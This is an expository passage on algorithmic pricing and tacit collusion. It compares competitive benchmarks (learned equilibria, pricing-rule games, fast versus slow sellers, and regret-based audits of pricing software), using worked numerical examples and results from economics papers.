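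The memory required can be short. In the earlier example with P = 1 − Q and no costs, each of two firms earns 0.111 in the one-shot equilibrium and 0.125 if they share the monopoly output. A firm that departs from the shared monopoly output gains 0.016 once and loses 0.014 in every round of punishment at the one-shot quantities. Two rounds are therefore enough to deter very patient firms that observe output accurately. Longer memory never lowers the minimum profit that firms expect in the selected equilibrium, because firms with long memories can still use any strategy that needs only a short one.

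The theorem is a strong warning about this kind of learning, but it can't be used to predict how pricing software in general will behave. The firms need a model of the market, and they have to start and finish their blocks of learning together. Computation also grows quickly with the length of memory. For unequal firms, the theorem compares only the lowest profit with the lowest one-shot profit, so it doesn't guarantee that every firm earns more than its own one-shot profit.

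Other learning rules lead to different prices. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* reports that two algorithms designed to drive regret towards zero settled on the one-shot Nash price in a logit market where Q-learning did not. But the paper also proves that some other algorithms with the same regret guarantee can reach arbitrarily high prices if buyers have no outside option.

### Whether a learned equilibrium can be neutral

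The case for a learned benchmark is that it is realistic. There is little point in comparing agents with an equilibrium that no learning process would find, such as the one where sellers punish each other for charging more than 1.20. If every competent program ended up at 1.766, it would seem unfair to blame one pair for not charging 1.473.

But a benchmark based on the agents' own learning rule removes the harm by definition. In the running example, agents that charge 1.766 do no harm when the benchmark is Q-learning, but they do harm when it is a learning rule that settles on the one-shot price. The argument from fairness is also factually wrong, since some learning rules do reach the one-shot price.

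Firms can also influence such a benchmark. In Wang and Wu's model, a designer can make one firm more willing to experiment at any given profit, which can steer learning towards equilibria that are more profitable for that firm. If the authorities measured harm against whatever the chosen rule predicted, a firm could reduce its measured harm by choosing a rule that predicts high prices.

A learned equilibrium is more useful for comparing two learning rules. An authority deciding whether to require a different program needs to know where prices would settle under the current program and under the alternative. The benchmark is then the outcome under the alternative, and someone has to justify choosing that program on other grounds, such as that firms used it before or could adopt it at little cost.

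## When agents choose pricing rules rather than prices

Many online sellers choose a pricing rule, such as "match the cheapest rival", and let software apply it for weeks instead of choosing each price directly. Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, describe two Amazon sellers of a book about flies. One seller's rule set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other's rule set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Each full round of updates raised both prices by about 27 per cent, until the book was listed at nearly $24 million.

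Those rules were a mistake, but a well-chosen rule can keep prices high at a profit, because a rival gains less from cutting its price if the rule lowers the other agent's price in response. An assessor can then base the benchmark on a one-shot game in which agents choose prices or one in which they choose rules, and the two games can have very different equilibria.

### How a rule weakens the incentive to cut prices

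Suppose each agent in the running market charges 1.766 plus 0.61 times the gap between its rival's price and 1.766. If both charge 1.766, neither price moves. A seller that cuts its price to 1.60 earns more if its rival's price is fixed. But under this rule the rival cuts its own price to about 1.66, and the seller's profit falls from 0.320 to 0.304.

The figure of 0.61 is the ratio of two effects on a seller's profit. Near a price of 1.766, a seller that raises its own price loses profit at a rate of 0.327 per unit of price, while a rise in its rival's price adds profit at a rate of 0.535. If the rival changes its price by 0.327 ÷ 0.535 = 0.61 for every unit the seller changes its own, the two effects cancel and the seller has no reason to move in either direction. Switching to another rule wouldn't help, since the rival would respond the same way to any price that rule produced. The two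 rules are therefore a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game in rules. Measured against that equilibrium, the harm at 1.766 is zero, compared with 0.263 against the one-shot equilibrium in prices.

Brown and MacKay prove that linear rules like this can support any pair of prices at which profits change smoothly. They exclude rules that jump to a punishment price, and if two rules are consistent with several pairs of prices, they assume the pair with the lowest joint profit results. High prices are still possible under both restrictions. Prices below the one-shot level are possible too, but only if a seller raises its price when its rival cuts, which seems unlikely.

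The one-shot equilibrium in prices also remains an equilibrium when sellers choose rules, but only if both rules ignore the rival's price. If each seller instead programs its most profitable response to the other's price, prices again settle at 1.473, but either seller could then earn more by setting a fixed, higher price and letting the other respond.

Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026), in *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, also find many equilibria when sellers use rules like those in commercial software. Their sellers have no costs, charge between 2 and 10, and can build 67,068 distinct rules. Every price from 2 to 10 is an equilibrium. In an experiment where people built the rules, average prices were highest when the software offered a ready-made tit-for-tat rule. A benchmark based on the rules people actually choose would therefore depend partly on which ready-made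 rules the software vendor offers.

### Five retailers with unequal speeds

Brown and MacKay recorded hourly prices of allergy drugs on the websites of Amazon, Walmart, Target, CVS and Walgreens from April 2018 to October 2019. They do not disclose which results belong to which retailer. Two retailers could change a price within an hour, one changed prices once a day, early in the morning, and two changed them once a week, just after midnight on Sunday.

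The fast retailers reacted to the slow ones. In the 72 hours after one of the weekly retailers changed a product's price, the fastest retailer changed its own price for that product 13 per cent more often than usual, and the second-fastest 34 per cent more often. The fast retailers were also cheaper. For identical products, the daily retailer charged about 10 per cent more than the fastest one, and the weekly retailers charged 28 and 33 per cent more.

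These data are strong evidence against the usual assumption that sellers set prices simultaneously, but weaker evidence that pricing speed causes the price gaps. Brown and MacKay compared pack sizes to check whether shipping and distribution costs were responsible, and concluded that these costs were not the main reason. Slower retailers might still have customers who care less about price, which could also explain the gaps.

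### A fast seller and a slow one

In the worked example, two sellers have no costs, and each sells 1 − (its own price) + (its rival's price) units. A seller whose rival charges p earns the most by charging (1 + p)/2. If both set their prices at the same time, each charges 1 and earns 1.

Now suppose seller 1 has to keep its price for a week, while seller 2 can respond immediately. Seller 1 knows that seller 2 will charge (1 + p_1)/2, so it expects to sell

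q_1 = 1 − p_1 + (1 + p_1)/2 = 3/2 − p_1/2.

Seller 1's profit, p_1(3/2 − p_1/2), is highest when p_1 is 1.5, and seller 2 responds with 1.25. Seller 1 loses customers but earns 1.125, and seller 2 earns 1.5625. Both earn more than before without any agreement or sacrifice. Seller 2 always charges whatever is most profitable at that moment, and seller 1 has little reason to cut its price because seller 2 would immediately cut too.

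A slower response has a smaller effect. If a share w of the week's sales comes after seller 2 responds, seller 1 charges 3/(3 − w). When w is one half, the prices are 1.2 and 1.1.

This demand describes shoppers spread along a street between two shops, where every shopper buys from one shop or the other. The shoppers' combined surplus is 1.50 if the sellers choose prices simultaneously, 0.78 if seller 2 responds immediately, and 0.50 if the sellers collude fully and both charge 1.5. Unequal speed alone therefore causes 72 per cent of the harm that full collusion causes.

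That share depends heavily on demand. In the running example, a slow seller whose rival responds immediately charges 1.638, and the fast rival charges 1.545. Consumer surplus falls from 0.715 to 0.609, only 27 per cent of the loss under full collusion. Brown and MacKay fitted a model to the five retailers' prices and market shares. They estimated that, compared with a simulated one-shot equilibrium in prices, algorithmic competition raised average prices by 5 per cent and profits by 10 per cent, and reduced consumer surplus by 4 per cent.

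Sellers may prefer to reprice at different speeds. Suppose each can reprice once or twice a week. Each earns a profit of 1 if they choose the same speed. If their speeds differ, the slower earns 1.08 and the faster 1.21. When both are slow, either would pay up to 21 per cent of its profit to become faster. When both are fast, either would pay up to 8 per cent to become slower, even though its rival would gain more from the change.

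### One seller raising prices alone

The fast seller in that example only responds to its rival. Brown and MacKay (2025), in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, give the fast seller a second advantage by having it program a pricing rule and keep that rule for a long time. Its rival considers only current-period profit, which rules out ordinary collusion.

Neither seller has any costs here, and each sells 1 − 0.75 × (its own price) + 0.5 × (its rival's price) units. The fast seller's rule is to charge 1.93 if the rival charges 2.15, and otherwise to charge the most profitable price given the rival's. The rival earns 0.76 by charging 2.15. Its best alternative is to charge 1.14, but the fast seller would then charge 1.05 and the rival would still earn 0.76, so it has nothing to gain by switching.

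| Fast seller's advantage | Fast seller's price | Rival's price | Fast seller's profit | Rival's profit | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (simultaneous prices) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| Commitment only | 1.14 | 1.05 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 2.11 |
| Speed only | 1.05 | 1.14 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 2.11 |
| Speed and commitment | 1.93 | 2.15 | 1.21 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Full collusion, for comparison | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

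Speed or commitment alone has little effect, but together they leave buyers slightly worse off than full collusion would. The fast seller pushes its rival's price above the collusive level to win some of the rival's customers. It earns more than it would under full collusion, although joint profit is lower. Brown and MacKay keep the finding about buyers in their revised version.

The monopoly outcome is therefore not always the worst for buyers. With speed and commitment, buyers lose 102 per cent of what they would lose under full collusion, even though the profit-gain index, which is based on the two sellers' average profit, is 0.94, just short of the monopoly level. In the running market, the same calculation gives prices of about 1.85 and 2.05 and a consumer surplus of 0.322, compared with 0.327 under monopoly. The difference from monopoly is small in both markets, so the monopoly outcome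 is still a reasonable guide to how much buyers can lose, though it isn't a strict limit.

These results assume an extreme case, in which the fast seller responds instantly and never changes its rule. Even if it never changes its rule, the rival's price exceeds the collusive level only if the fast seller's response is in force for more than about 80 per cent of each period. Less extreme versions still raise prices a lot. If the rule immediately matches the rival's price, both sellers charge the collusive price of 2. A linear rule can lead a rival that learns by trial and error to charge 1.73, even though the rival does not know the rule exists. Even against ten rivals, the coercive rule raises prices 18 per cent above the one-shot level.

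### Rules that both sellers can revise

Lamba and Zhuk (2022), in *Pricing with algorithms*, study two sellers who each use a pricing rule and can revise it at random times, perhaps five times a year. Between revisions, the software responds to price changes almost instantly. When a seller revises its rule, it considers only its rival's current rule, so the outcome is a Markov perfect equilibrium.

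The simplest version has two prices (the one-shot Nash price and the monopoly price) and four possible rules. A seller can always charge the low price, always charge the high price, copy its rival (tit-for-tat), or do the opposite of its rival.

Always charging the low price can't last, because either seller can invite the other to raise prices without losing profit. Suppose seller A always charges the low price. Seller B loses nothing by switching to tit-for-tat, since it will also charge the low price for as long as A does. When A next revises its rule, B will copy a high price, so A also chooses tit-for-tat and starts with the high price. Both then keep charging the high price.

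The monopoly price is the only possible outcome if the two sellers' combined profit when one undercuts the other is less than one seller's profit when both charge the high price plus its profit when both charge the low price. Lamba and Zhuk show that this always holds for linear and logit demand. In the running market, a seller charging 1.473 against a rival's 1.925 earns 0.368 and the rival earns 0.118, for a total of 0.486. A seller earns 0.337 when both charge 1.925 and 0.223 when both charge 1.473, for a total of 0.560. The two-price version of the running market therefore always ends at 1.925, whereas the Markov perfect equilibrium of the game in prices is 1.473. Agents are limited to reacting to the same things in both games, but having them choose rules instead of prices moves the benchmark from one end of the scale to the other.

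With more than two prices, the result is a little weaker. According to *Supplemental Appendix to Pricing with algorithms* (Lamba and Zhuk, 2026), which accompanies a paper forthcoming in *American Economic Review: Insights*, both sellers earn at least the one-shot profit, and at least one eventually earns close to the monopoly profit or more. If sellers can also react to the history of each other's rules, a wide range of outcomes is possible again, as in the folk theorem. But the strategies needed to keep prices low can be bizarre. In one example, a seller's attempt at tit-for-tat leads to 13 consecutive choices of the always-low rule, then one of always-high, with no clear pattern after that.

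The argument relies on sellers being able to work out each other's rules easily, by trying a few prices and watching the response. That is plausible for a rule that reacts only to a rival's price, but much less so for software that also uses stock levels and demand forecasts, because the same price could bring different responses on different days.

### Independent choice of settings as the benchmark

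When firms use learning programs, the choice that matters may be the program's settings rather than a pricing rule. In *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, each of two firms chooses a learning rate, a discount factor and a rate of random pricing for its Q-learning program. Each setting has ten options, which gives 1,000 combinations per firm and a million pairs. The paper simulated each pair 40 times for 40,000 rounds. A firm's payoff was its average profit over all rounds, including those in which its program was still learning.

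In the only Nash equilibrium, both firms choose a learning rate of 0.12 and a discount factor of 0.22, and let their programs pick a random price 28 per cent of the time. The resulting prices are noisy and only slightly above the competitive level. The pairs of settings with the highest profits are not equilibria, since at least one firm could do better by changing its own settings. The paper concludes that sustained high prices require firms to choose settings jointly, which it calls orchestration. Harm from cooperation would then be the difference between the observed outcome and the outcome when firms choose settings independently.

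*Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* offers some support. In its experiments, prices stayed above the competitive level only when all sellers ran the same version of certain algorithms, and the effect disappeared as the number of sellers grew. But sellers could run the same version without any agreement if they bought it from the same vendor.

The result also depends on whether profits during learning count and which programs firms can choose. Random pricing is expensive when those profits count, but a firm that trains its program in a simulator avoids most of that expense. The available settings keep the rate of random pricing constant, so no firm could choose the declining rate that Calvano and colleagues used. A wider choice of software can also change the result. *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and Simple Rule-Based Pricing* finds conditions under which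 one firm independently chooses a learning program and the other a simple rule. The learning program can then learn to cooperate fully, although the pairing leads to price cycles when the products are close substitutes.

The orchestration paper proposes testing whether observed prices show the noise that independently chosen settings would produce. Steady prices fail this test whether they are high or at cost, so failing it is evidence of collusion only if prices are also high. Even then, the firms may be using software that the game does not include.

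### Which game defines competition

The running market gives very different answers depending on the game.

| Game that defines competition | Prices | Consumer surplus | Harm at 1.766 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sellers choose prices simultaneously | 1.473 and 1.473 | 0.715 | 0.263 |
| A fast seller responds to a slow one | 1.545 and 1.638 | 0.609 | 0.157 |
| Both sellers use the linear rule with a slope of 0.61 | 1.766 and 1.766 | 0.452 | 0 |
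| Both sellers revise their rules, with two prices available | 1.925 and 1.925 | 0.327 | −0.125 |
| A fast seller commits to a rule against a short-sighted rival | 1.85 and 2.05 | 0.322 | −0.130 |

One reading is that pricing software can harm buyers without collusion, and that the one-shot price of 1.473 is the right benchmark for measuring that harm. The other is that 1.473 is out of date because it is based on sellers choosing prices simultaneously, which they no longer do.

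The second reading is right about speed. Two shops, one repricing hourly and the other weekly, would not charge 1.473 even if each acted alone. An assessor who attributes the full 0.263 to cooperation therefore overstates its effect by 0.106.

But not every equilibrium in rules should count as competitive. One test is whether a seller that sees its rival's current price would want to override its own rule. The fast seller in the second row wouldn't, since its rule already gives the most profitable response. With the 0.61 rule, a seller facing a price of 1.766 would earn more in the short run by charging 1.60. The coercive seller in the linear example could raise its profit from 1.21 to 1.44 by cutting its price to 1.38. Rules like these are profitable only because they change what the rival charges. As with a learned benchmark, including them in the benchmark would let sellers erase the measured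 harm through their choice of rule. Failing the test doesn't prove bad intent, though, since a shop may match its rival's prices simply because that is easy to program.

The first reading is right about buyers, who lose the 0.106 whether or not anyone cooperated. Competition law generally applies only when there is an agreement, and here there may be none. This is the main argument for regulating how firms set prices. Capping prices would require a large bureaucracy and could cause shortages, so the more promising proposals restrict the pricing software.

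One option is to make all sellers update their prices at the same time, such as 6 a.m. each day. This is easy to enforce and removes the advantage of repricing faster than rivals, but sellers would react more slowly to changes in costs or demand, and a shared schedule might make collusion easier. The other option is to ban software from using rivals' prices. Sellers could still reprice whenever they liked, but a regulator would have to inspect their programs, and the ban would also stop software from automatically matching a rival's price cut.

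The two options address different harms. A shared schedule would recover the 0.106 that buyers lose when a fast seller responds to a slow one. It wouldn't help with the Q-learning programs that produced the price of 1.766, because they already set prices simultaneously. A ban on using rivals' prices might help there, because those programs came much closer to the one-shot outcome when they had no memory of past prices. But it wouldn't be a complete remedy, since some other memoryless programs have ended up with high prices.

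## Judging each agent by its regret

A regret standard takes the prices an agent actually faced as given and measures how much more profit the agent could have earned against them. The analyst doesn't have to choose a game and solve it for the whole market, as an equilibrium benchmark in prices or pricing rules would require. The analyst calculates regret separately for each agent, so one seller can fail the standard while its rival passes.

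### Two kinds of regret

Let u_t(p) be the profit a seller would have made in round t by charging p, given what its rival charged in that round. Let p_t be the price the seller did charge. Over T rounds, its best-in-hindsight regret is

(1/T) × [max over p of Σ u_t(p) − Σ u_t(p_t)].

The alternative here is one fixed price, charged in every round. Swap regret allows a different replacement for each price the seller used. A rule f says what to charge instead of each price, and the regret is

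(1/T) × max over f of Σ [u_t(f(p_t)) − u_t(p_t)].

Since f can replace every price with the same one, swap regret is never smaller than best-in-hindsight regret.

For example, two sellers offer an identical good that costs 2 to supply. One buyer arrives each round, will pay up to 10, and buys from the cheaper seller. If the prices are equal, the sellers split the sale. Prices are whole numbers.

| Round | Rival's price | Seller's price | Profit | Profit at 6 throughout | Profit with 9 in place of 10 |
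|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Total | | | 16 | 16 | 19 |

No fixed price would have earned more than 16, so best-in-hindsight regret is zero. But the seller matched its rival's price of 10 in the last round, and replacing 10 with 9 to undercut it would have added 3. Swap regret is therefore 3 ÷ 4, or 0.75 per round. The rival does badly on both measures because it earned 4 in total and could have earned 12 by charging 5 throughout.

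In the running market, both agents charge 1.766. Either agent's best reply is about 1.60, which would raise its profit from 0.320 to 0.350. Both kinds of regret equal 0.029 per round, and they match because the agent uses only one price. The next table repeats the calculation for other prices.

| Price both charge | Regret per seller | Harm to buyers, measured from 1.473 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.20 | 0.023 | −0.263 |
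| 1.473 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.766 | 0.029 | 0.263 |
| 1.925 | 0.074 | 0.388 |

Regret is a poor measure of harm. It is nearly the same at prices of 1.20 and 1.766, although buyers gain at one price and lose as much at the other. Regret can show which sellers passed up profitable price changes, but measuring what that cost buyers requires another benchmark.

Both formulas also hold the rival's prices fixed, which matters when a rival reacts. Suppose a slow seller charges 1.638 because a fast rival will answer with 1.545. Its regret is 0.016, since 1.504 would have earned more if the rival had still charged 1.545. A variant called policy regret counts the rival's reaction, and the slow seller has no policy regret. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) reject this variant as a standard in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* because sellers can satisfy it without best responding in each round. Choosing between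 the two versions is much like choosing whether to model sellers as picking prices or pricing rules.

### The equilibria that regret leads to

Imagine a mediator who picks a round at random from the market's records and privately tells each seller what it charged in that round. The records form a correlated equilibrium if no seller, after hearing its price, would rather charge a different one. They form a coarse correlated equilibrium if no seller would rather commit to a fixed price before hearing anything. The second condition is weaker, because a seller may want to change one of its recorded prices and still prefer following all of them to charging any fixed price.

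These conditions restate the two regret formulas. Hartline shows in his review that play is a correlated equilibrium when nobody has swap regret, and a coarse correlated equilibrium when nobody has best-in-hindsight regret. Every Nash equilibrium meets both conditions. The results apply to the records as a whole, so prices can cycle forever without violating either condition.

Hartline and colleagues argue that no sensible standard can forbid correlated prices, though they may look suspicious, because sellers who know the same facts about demand respond alike. Hotels in a business district, for example, all charge more during the week.

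A second example shows why an auditor should test swap regret instead of the weaker kind. Two sellers have costs of 0.1 and 0.2, and each buyer's values for the two products are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The equilibrium prices are about 0.50 and 0.55. Seller 2 instead always charges 0.66. Seller 1 can recognise buyers who value both products at 0.5 or less, and it charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66.

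Seller 1 earns about 0.178 per round. The best single price, about 0.52, would have earned 0.177, so its best-in-hindsight regret is slightly negative and it passes the weaker test. Its gain from private information offsets its loss from not undercutting seller 2, so this test misses the loss. Swap regret separates the two, because it shows that charging 0.60 whenever seller 1 charged 0.66 would have added about 0.013 per round.

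The problem can arise without private information. In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) construct a market without any, in which one seller uses a mean-based program. Such a program rarely charges a price whose average profit over the whole history is clearly below the best. A rival can exploit this by building up a history that makes high prices look good long after they have stopped being the best reply. Both sellers charge more than the equilibrium price in a fixed share of rounds and earn more than in any correlated equilibrium, yet best-in-hindsight regret tends to zero for both. A program that minimises swap regret is harder to exploit in this way because it tracks regret separately for each price.

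### How the audit works

The audit that Hartline, Long and Zhang proposed in 2024 needs, for each round, the price a seller charged, the quantity it sold, and the probabilities with which its program chose among the available prices. The auditor doesn't need the source code, the rivals' prices or a model of demand. The only assumption about demand is that a higher price never increases a seller's sales. The refined 2025 version has four steps.

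1. **Estimate sales at every price.** The auditor divides the sales in each round by the probability of the price charged, and enters zero for the other prices that the program might have charged. If a program charges 1.60 in one round out of ten and then sells to 58 per cent of buyers, the entry is 5.8 once and zero nine times, which averages to the correct 0.58. For a price the program had no chance of charging, the auditor uses the estimate for the nearest lower price it might have charged, or assumes that everybody would have bought if there is no such price.
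2. **Calculate swap regret.** For each price, the auditor finds the replacement that would have added the most profit, and then adds up these gains.
3. **Allow for unknown costs.** The auditor repeats the calculation over a range of plausible costs and keeps the lowest regret. The gain from any one replacement changes in a straight line with cost, so the minimum is easy to find.
4. **Add a margin of error.** The margin shrinks as rounds accumulate and grows if the program rarely charges some of its prices. The seller passes if estimated regret plus the margin is at most twice a chosen target r.

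Step 1 deliberately overstates sales at untried prices, which puts the burden of proof on the seller. Suppose both sellers in the running market always charge 1.466, the price closest to 1.473 on the list of 15. Neither has any data on other prices, so the auditor assumes that a seller charging 1.97 would have kept all its customers. Each seller appears to have given up about 0.24 per round, so it fails even though its true regret is close to zero.

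To pass the audit, a seller has to experiment with its prices. The original version required it to charge every price on the list with some minimum probability. If there are 15 prices and the minimum is 1 per cent each, the seller has to price at random in 15 per cent of rounds. Hartline and colleagues dropped that requirement in the refined version so that sellers could avoid prices they had good reason not to charge. If a seller has no record of its probabilities, the auditor can estimate them from how often each price appears in a short period, provided the seller's program changes slowly.

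The amount of data is a more serious obstacle. With k prices, a highest price of P, a lowest probability of π for any price in use, and an error rate of α, the guarantee requires

T ≥ 2·ln(2k²/α) × (kP/r)² × (1/π + 1)².

For the 15 prices of the running market, with r = 0.01, π = 0.01 and α = 0.05, this is about 1.6 trillion rounds, which would take about 50,000 years at one price change a second. The formula covers the worst case, and the estimates can be informative long before the guarantee applies. But an auditor who relied on them before then would have to justify the error margin another way.

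The audit is based only on what a seller actually did. Hartline and colleagues imagine a seller who tosses a coin to decide whether to run a collusive program or a competitive one. If the coin picks the competitive program, the seller passes. They prove that observed data could never support a stricter test, because the data contain no information about the program that wasn't run.

It also fails sellers who are merely bad at pricing, including those who charge too little. Its proponents reply that a firm that wants to make money has no good reason to use a program that doesn't optimise when better ones are readily available. That is reasonable for a large retailer, but a small shop that charges 1.20 out of habit would need an exemption.

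### When the auditor doesn't know the cost

Step 3 uses each seller's lowest regret across the range of costs the auditor allows, so a wider range favors the seller more. At a cost of 1, an agent charging 1.766 has a regret of 0.029. If the auditor allows costs of up to 1.20, the agent's lowest regret is 0.005. If the range extends to 1.34, it is zero, because 1.766 is the one-shot Nash price at a cost of 1.34.

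Hartline and colleagues tested whether ordinary software would benefit from this. They ran Q-learning programs without memory in the market with costs of 0.1 and 0.2, in 100 runs of a million rounds each. The programs usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the equilibrium prices of 0.50 and 0.55. Seller 1's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.1, but only 0.003 at a cost of 0.3. If the threshold were 0.006, seller 1 would fail if the auditor knew its cost but pass if the auditor considered 0.3 plausible.

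Neither seller had lied. The programs had the true costs and still set prices that would have been competitive for a product with higher costs. Hartline and colleagues therefore recommend investigating what costs are reasonable in each market. They also suggest that outside software vendors could be required to log the costs that sellers enter. The audit needs less information than the Nash benchmark, which also depends on demand, but it is no less sensitive to errors in cost.

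### High prices from poor learning

Programs without memory can't punish a rival, so their high prices must have another cause. One is a program's estimates of the profit from prices it didn't charge.

John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes studied this in a market where, as in the four-round example, the cost is 2 and the monopoly price is 10. Suppose a program tries 9 while its rival charges 5, and sells nothing. Ordinary Q-learning updates only the estimate for the price just charged, so the estimate for 9 stays low until the program tries it again. If both programs later settle on 10 and earn 4 each, neither program's estimate reflects the 7 that it would now earn by charging 9. A program with full feedback would have this figure immediately, because after every round it calculates what each price would have earned. Hartline reports that in Asker, Fershtman and Pakes's experiments,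 full feedback led to competitive prices and partial feedback to higher ones.

Another source is experiments that coincide. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021) studied a program that charges the price with the highest estimated profit plus a bonus for prices it has tried less often. According to *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026), two copies of this program in a market without random noise reach the same internal state after two rounds and charge identical prices from then on. Each copy therefore gets profit data only for matching prices, and never for undercutting the other. Each earns 3.5 when both charge 9 and 4 when both charge 10, so 10 looks better.

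Baek and colleagues show that firms don't need identical software for this. Like many real firms, theirs fit a demand curve to their own past prices and sales, charge the price that maximises estimated profit, and repeat. The curve leaves out the rival's price. In one of their markets, production costs nothing, and a firm that charges p while its rival charges r sells 1 − p + r/2 units. The Nash price is 2/3 and the monopoly price is 1.

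Suppose both firms start by independently trying prices around 0.50. Each finds that a higher price, about 0.625, would be more profitable, so both raise their prices at the same time. Their data now contain a period when both prices were low and a period when both were high. Each firm lost fewer customers than it would have if its rival had kept its price the same, so it concludes that customers don't care much about price. Both then raise their prices again. If the two prices moved exactly together, each firm would see sales of 1 − p/2 at price p, and the most profitable price would be 1, the monopoly price.

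Baek and colleagues prove that this is where prices end up when both firms start at the same price below 2/3, provided there is little initial experimentation and the run is long enough. If both firms start at the same price between the Nash and monopoly prices, they stay there. More generally, prices end up above the Nash level if both firms start above their best replies to each other's average price, or both start below them. With two firms, these cases cover at least a quarter of possible pairs of starting prices.

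They found the same pattern in a simulation of 801 Boston rental homes, where rents rose above the Nash level from most starting points. But they set the homes' costs to make existing rents the Nash equilibrium, so the simulation can't show whether those rents were already too high.

A firm would have trouble noticing the mistake, because both firms earn 0.50 at the monopoly price and only 0.444 at the Nash price. A regret test would reveal it. When its rival charges 1, a firm's best reply is 0.75, which would earn 0.5625 instead of 0.50, so each firm's regret is 0.0625. The firms can correct the mistake by continuing to experiment independently, which shows them how customers respond when only one price changes.

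Many standard learning programs don't make these mistakes. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proves that two mean-based programs with vanishing best-in-hindsight regret end up at competitive prices when they sell an identical good. The highest price on the list always earns clearly less on average than some lower price, so both programs stop using it. This repeats with the next-highest price until only prices close to cost are left.

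The proof assumes that each program can work out what its other prices would have earned. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* reaches a similar conclusion for some programs that see only their own profit. Neither result implies that competition develops quickly. In the proof by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, the bound on the number of rounds grows with k^(3k), where k is the number of prices. When k is 20, k^(3k) has 79 digits.

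### A rival that never reacts

The same kind of program fares very differently against a seller that isn't learning. In the main theorem of Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, two sellers offer an identical good that costs them nothing to produce. The buyer always buys at any price up to 1, so the monopoly price is 1 and the competitive price is close to zero. The first seller, the learner, uses any program whose regret vanishes. The second, the optimiser, uses any strategy that earns it at least as much as choosing prices at random. Both then earn a fixed fraction of the monopoly profit, however finely the list divides the range of prices.

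Random pricing shows why. If the optimiser's price is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, a learner charging p makes the sale with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average. Its earnings are highest when p is 1/2, so the learner settles there and earns 1/4. The optimiser sells whenever its price is below 1/2 and earns 1/8 on average. The buyer pays an average of 3/8 in a market where competition would bring the price close to zero.

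The optimiser can do much better by making high prices more common. Suppose its price exceeds p with probability 0.368/p, for every p from 0.368 to 1. The learner then earns 0.368 at any price in that range, because the higher price exactly offsets the lost sales. A slight change to the odds makes the learner settle just below 1. The optimiser undercuts it 63 per cent of the time and also earns 0.368 on average, so the buyer pays about 0.74. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found the same figure by computer for lists of up to 200 prices, although the constants in their proofs are much smaller.

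Neither seller can gain much by changing its program. The learner is already making the best reply to a fixed pattern of prices. The optimiser could undercut the learner in every round, but the learner would respond by lowering its price. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues conclude that two sellers can both optimise successfully, without threats, and still charge close to the monopoly price. They suggest widening the definition of algorithmic collusion to include such cases.

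The regret figures support Hartline's reply that only the optimiser behaves non-competitively. The learner has no regret, while the optimiser's regret is about 0.63 per round. The optimiser earns 0.368 per round against a rival charging just under 1, but would have earned nearly 1 by undercutting that price every time.

Hartline's deeper argument is that a definition of collusion must leave each seller a way to avoid it. For a learner, facing a fixed pattern of prices is the same as facing steady demand, and any pricing program worth using learns the best price for steady demand. If doing so counted as collusion, no good program could avoid it. Hartline accepts that a regulator may not be able to tell a seller who is manipulating the market from one who sets high prices out of ignorance, and concludes that regulation has to cover both.

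The theorem remains a problem for a regulator who audits only some sellers. A dominant firm could pass every audit while an unaudited rival kept both firms' prices high. The audit ensures competitive prices only if every seller has to pass it.

How high prices go also depends on the market. The theorem extends to logit demand, but only where buyers are very sensitive to price differences, and that version has no outside option. In the running market, the two products are less alike and buyers can choose neither. If one seller held its price at 1.638, a learner would charge 1.545. A slow seller and a fast one would charge these same prices, so the harm to buyers is again only 0.106.

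### Whether learners can reach a Nash equilibrium

Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026) prove in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* that broad classes of good learning programs can't always reach a Nash equilibrium, so it seems harsh to use one as the baseline for measuring harm. They illustrate the idea with one player who has three actions and whose payoffs depend on which of two states the world is in.

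| Player's choice | Payoff in state 1 | Payoff in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Action 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Action 3 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds, with state 1 in the first 50 and state 2 in the rest. The player doesn't know this in advance and uses a program that guarantees no swap regret, which we take to mean exactly zero for simplicity.

In the first half, the program has to play action 1, because state 1 might last forever and any other action would then cause regret. This earns 25. In the second half, action 1 loses 1 each time. The program can play it at most 25 more times, because beyond that, replacing action 1 with action 3 throughout would have earned more. It also can't play action 3 in state 2, because action 2 would earn more. So it must play action 2 at least 25 times, and its total is at least 25 − 25 + 25 = 25.

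Playing action 1 in every round would have lost 25, and playing either of the other two would have broken even. The player beat every fixed action by at least 1/4 per round, because the timing of its switch from action 1 to action 2 carries information about the state. In a Nash equilibrium, players choose independently, so their actions carry no information about each other and nobody can beat the best fixed action. The record of play therefore can't be a Nash equilibrium.

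The full proof replaces the changing state with a second player that uses a smooth learner, a program that moves only gradually from one action to another when the difference in payoff is tiny. Several standard programs are smooth learners, including multiplicative weights, which makes an action more likely as its past profits grow. For any number of rounds, there is a game in which the players' record stays at least a fixed distance from every Nash equilibrium. Hartline and colleagues take this as evidence against using Nash equilibrium as the standard for competition, and as an argument against laws that ban every implicit exchange of information between pricing programs.

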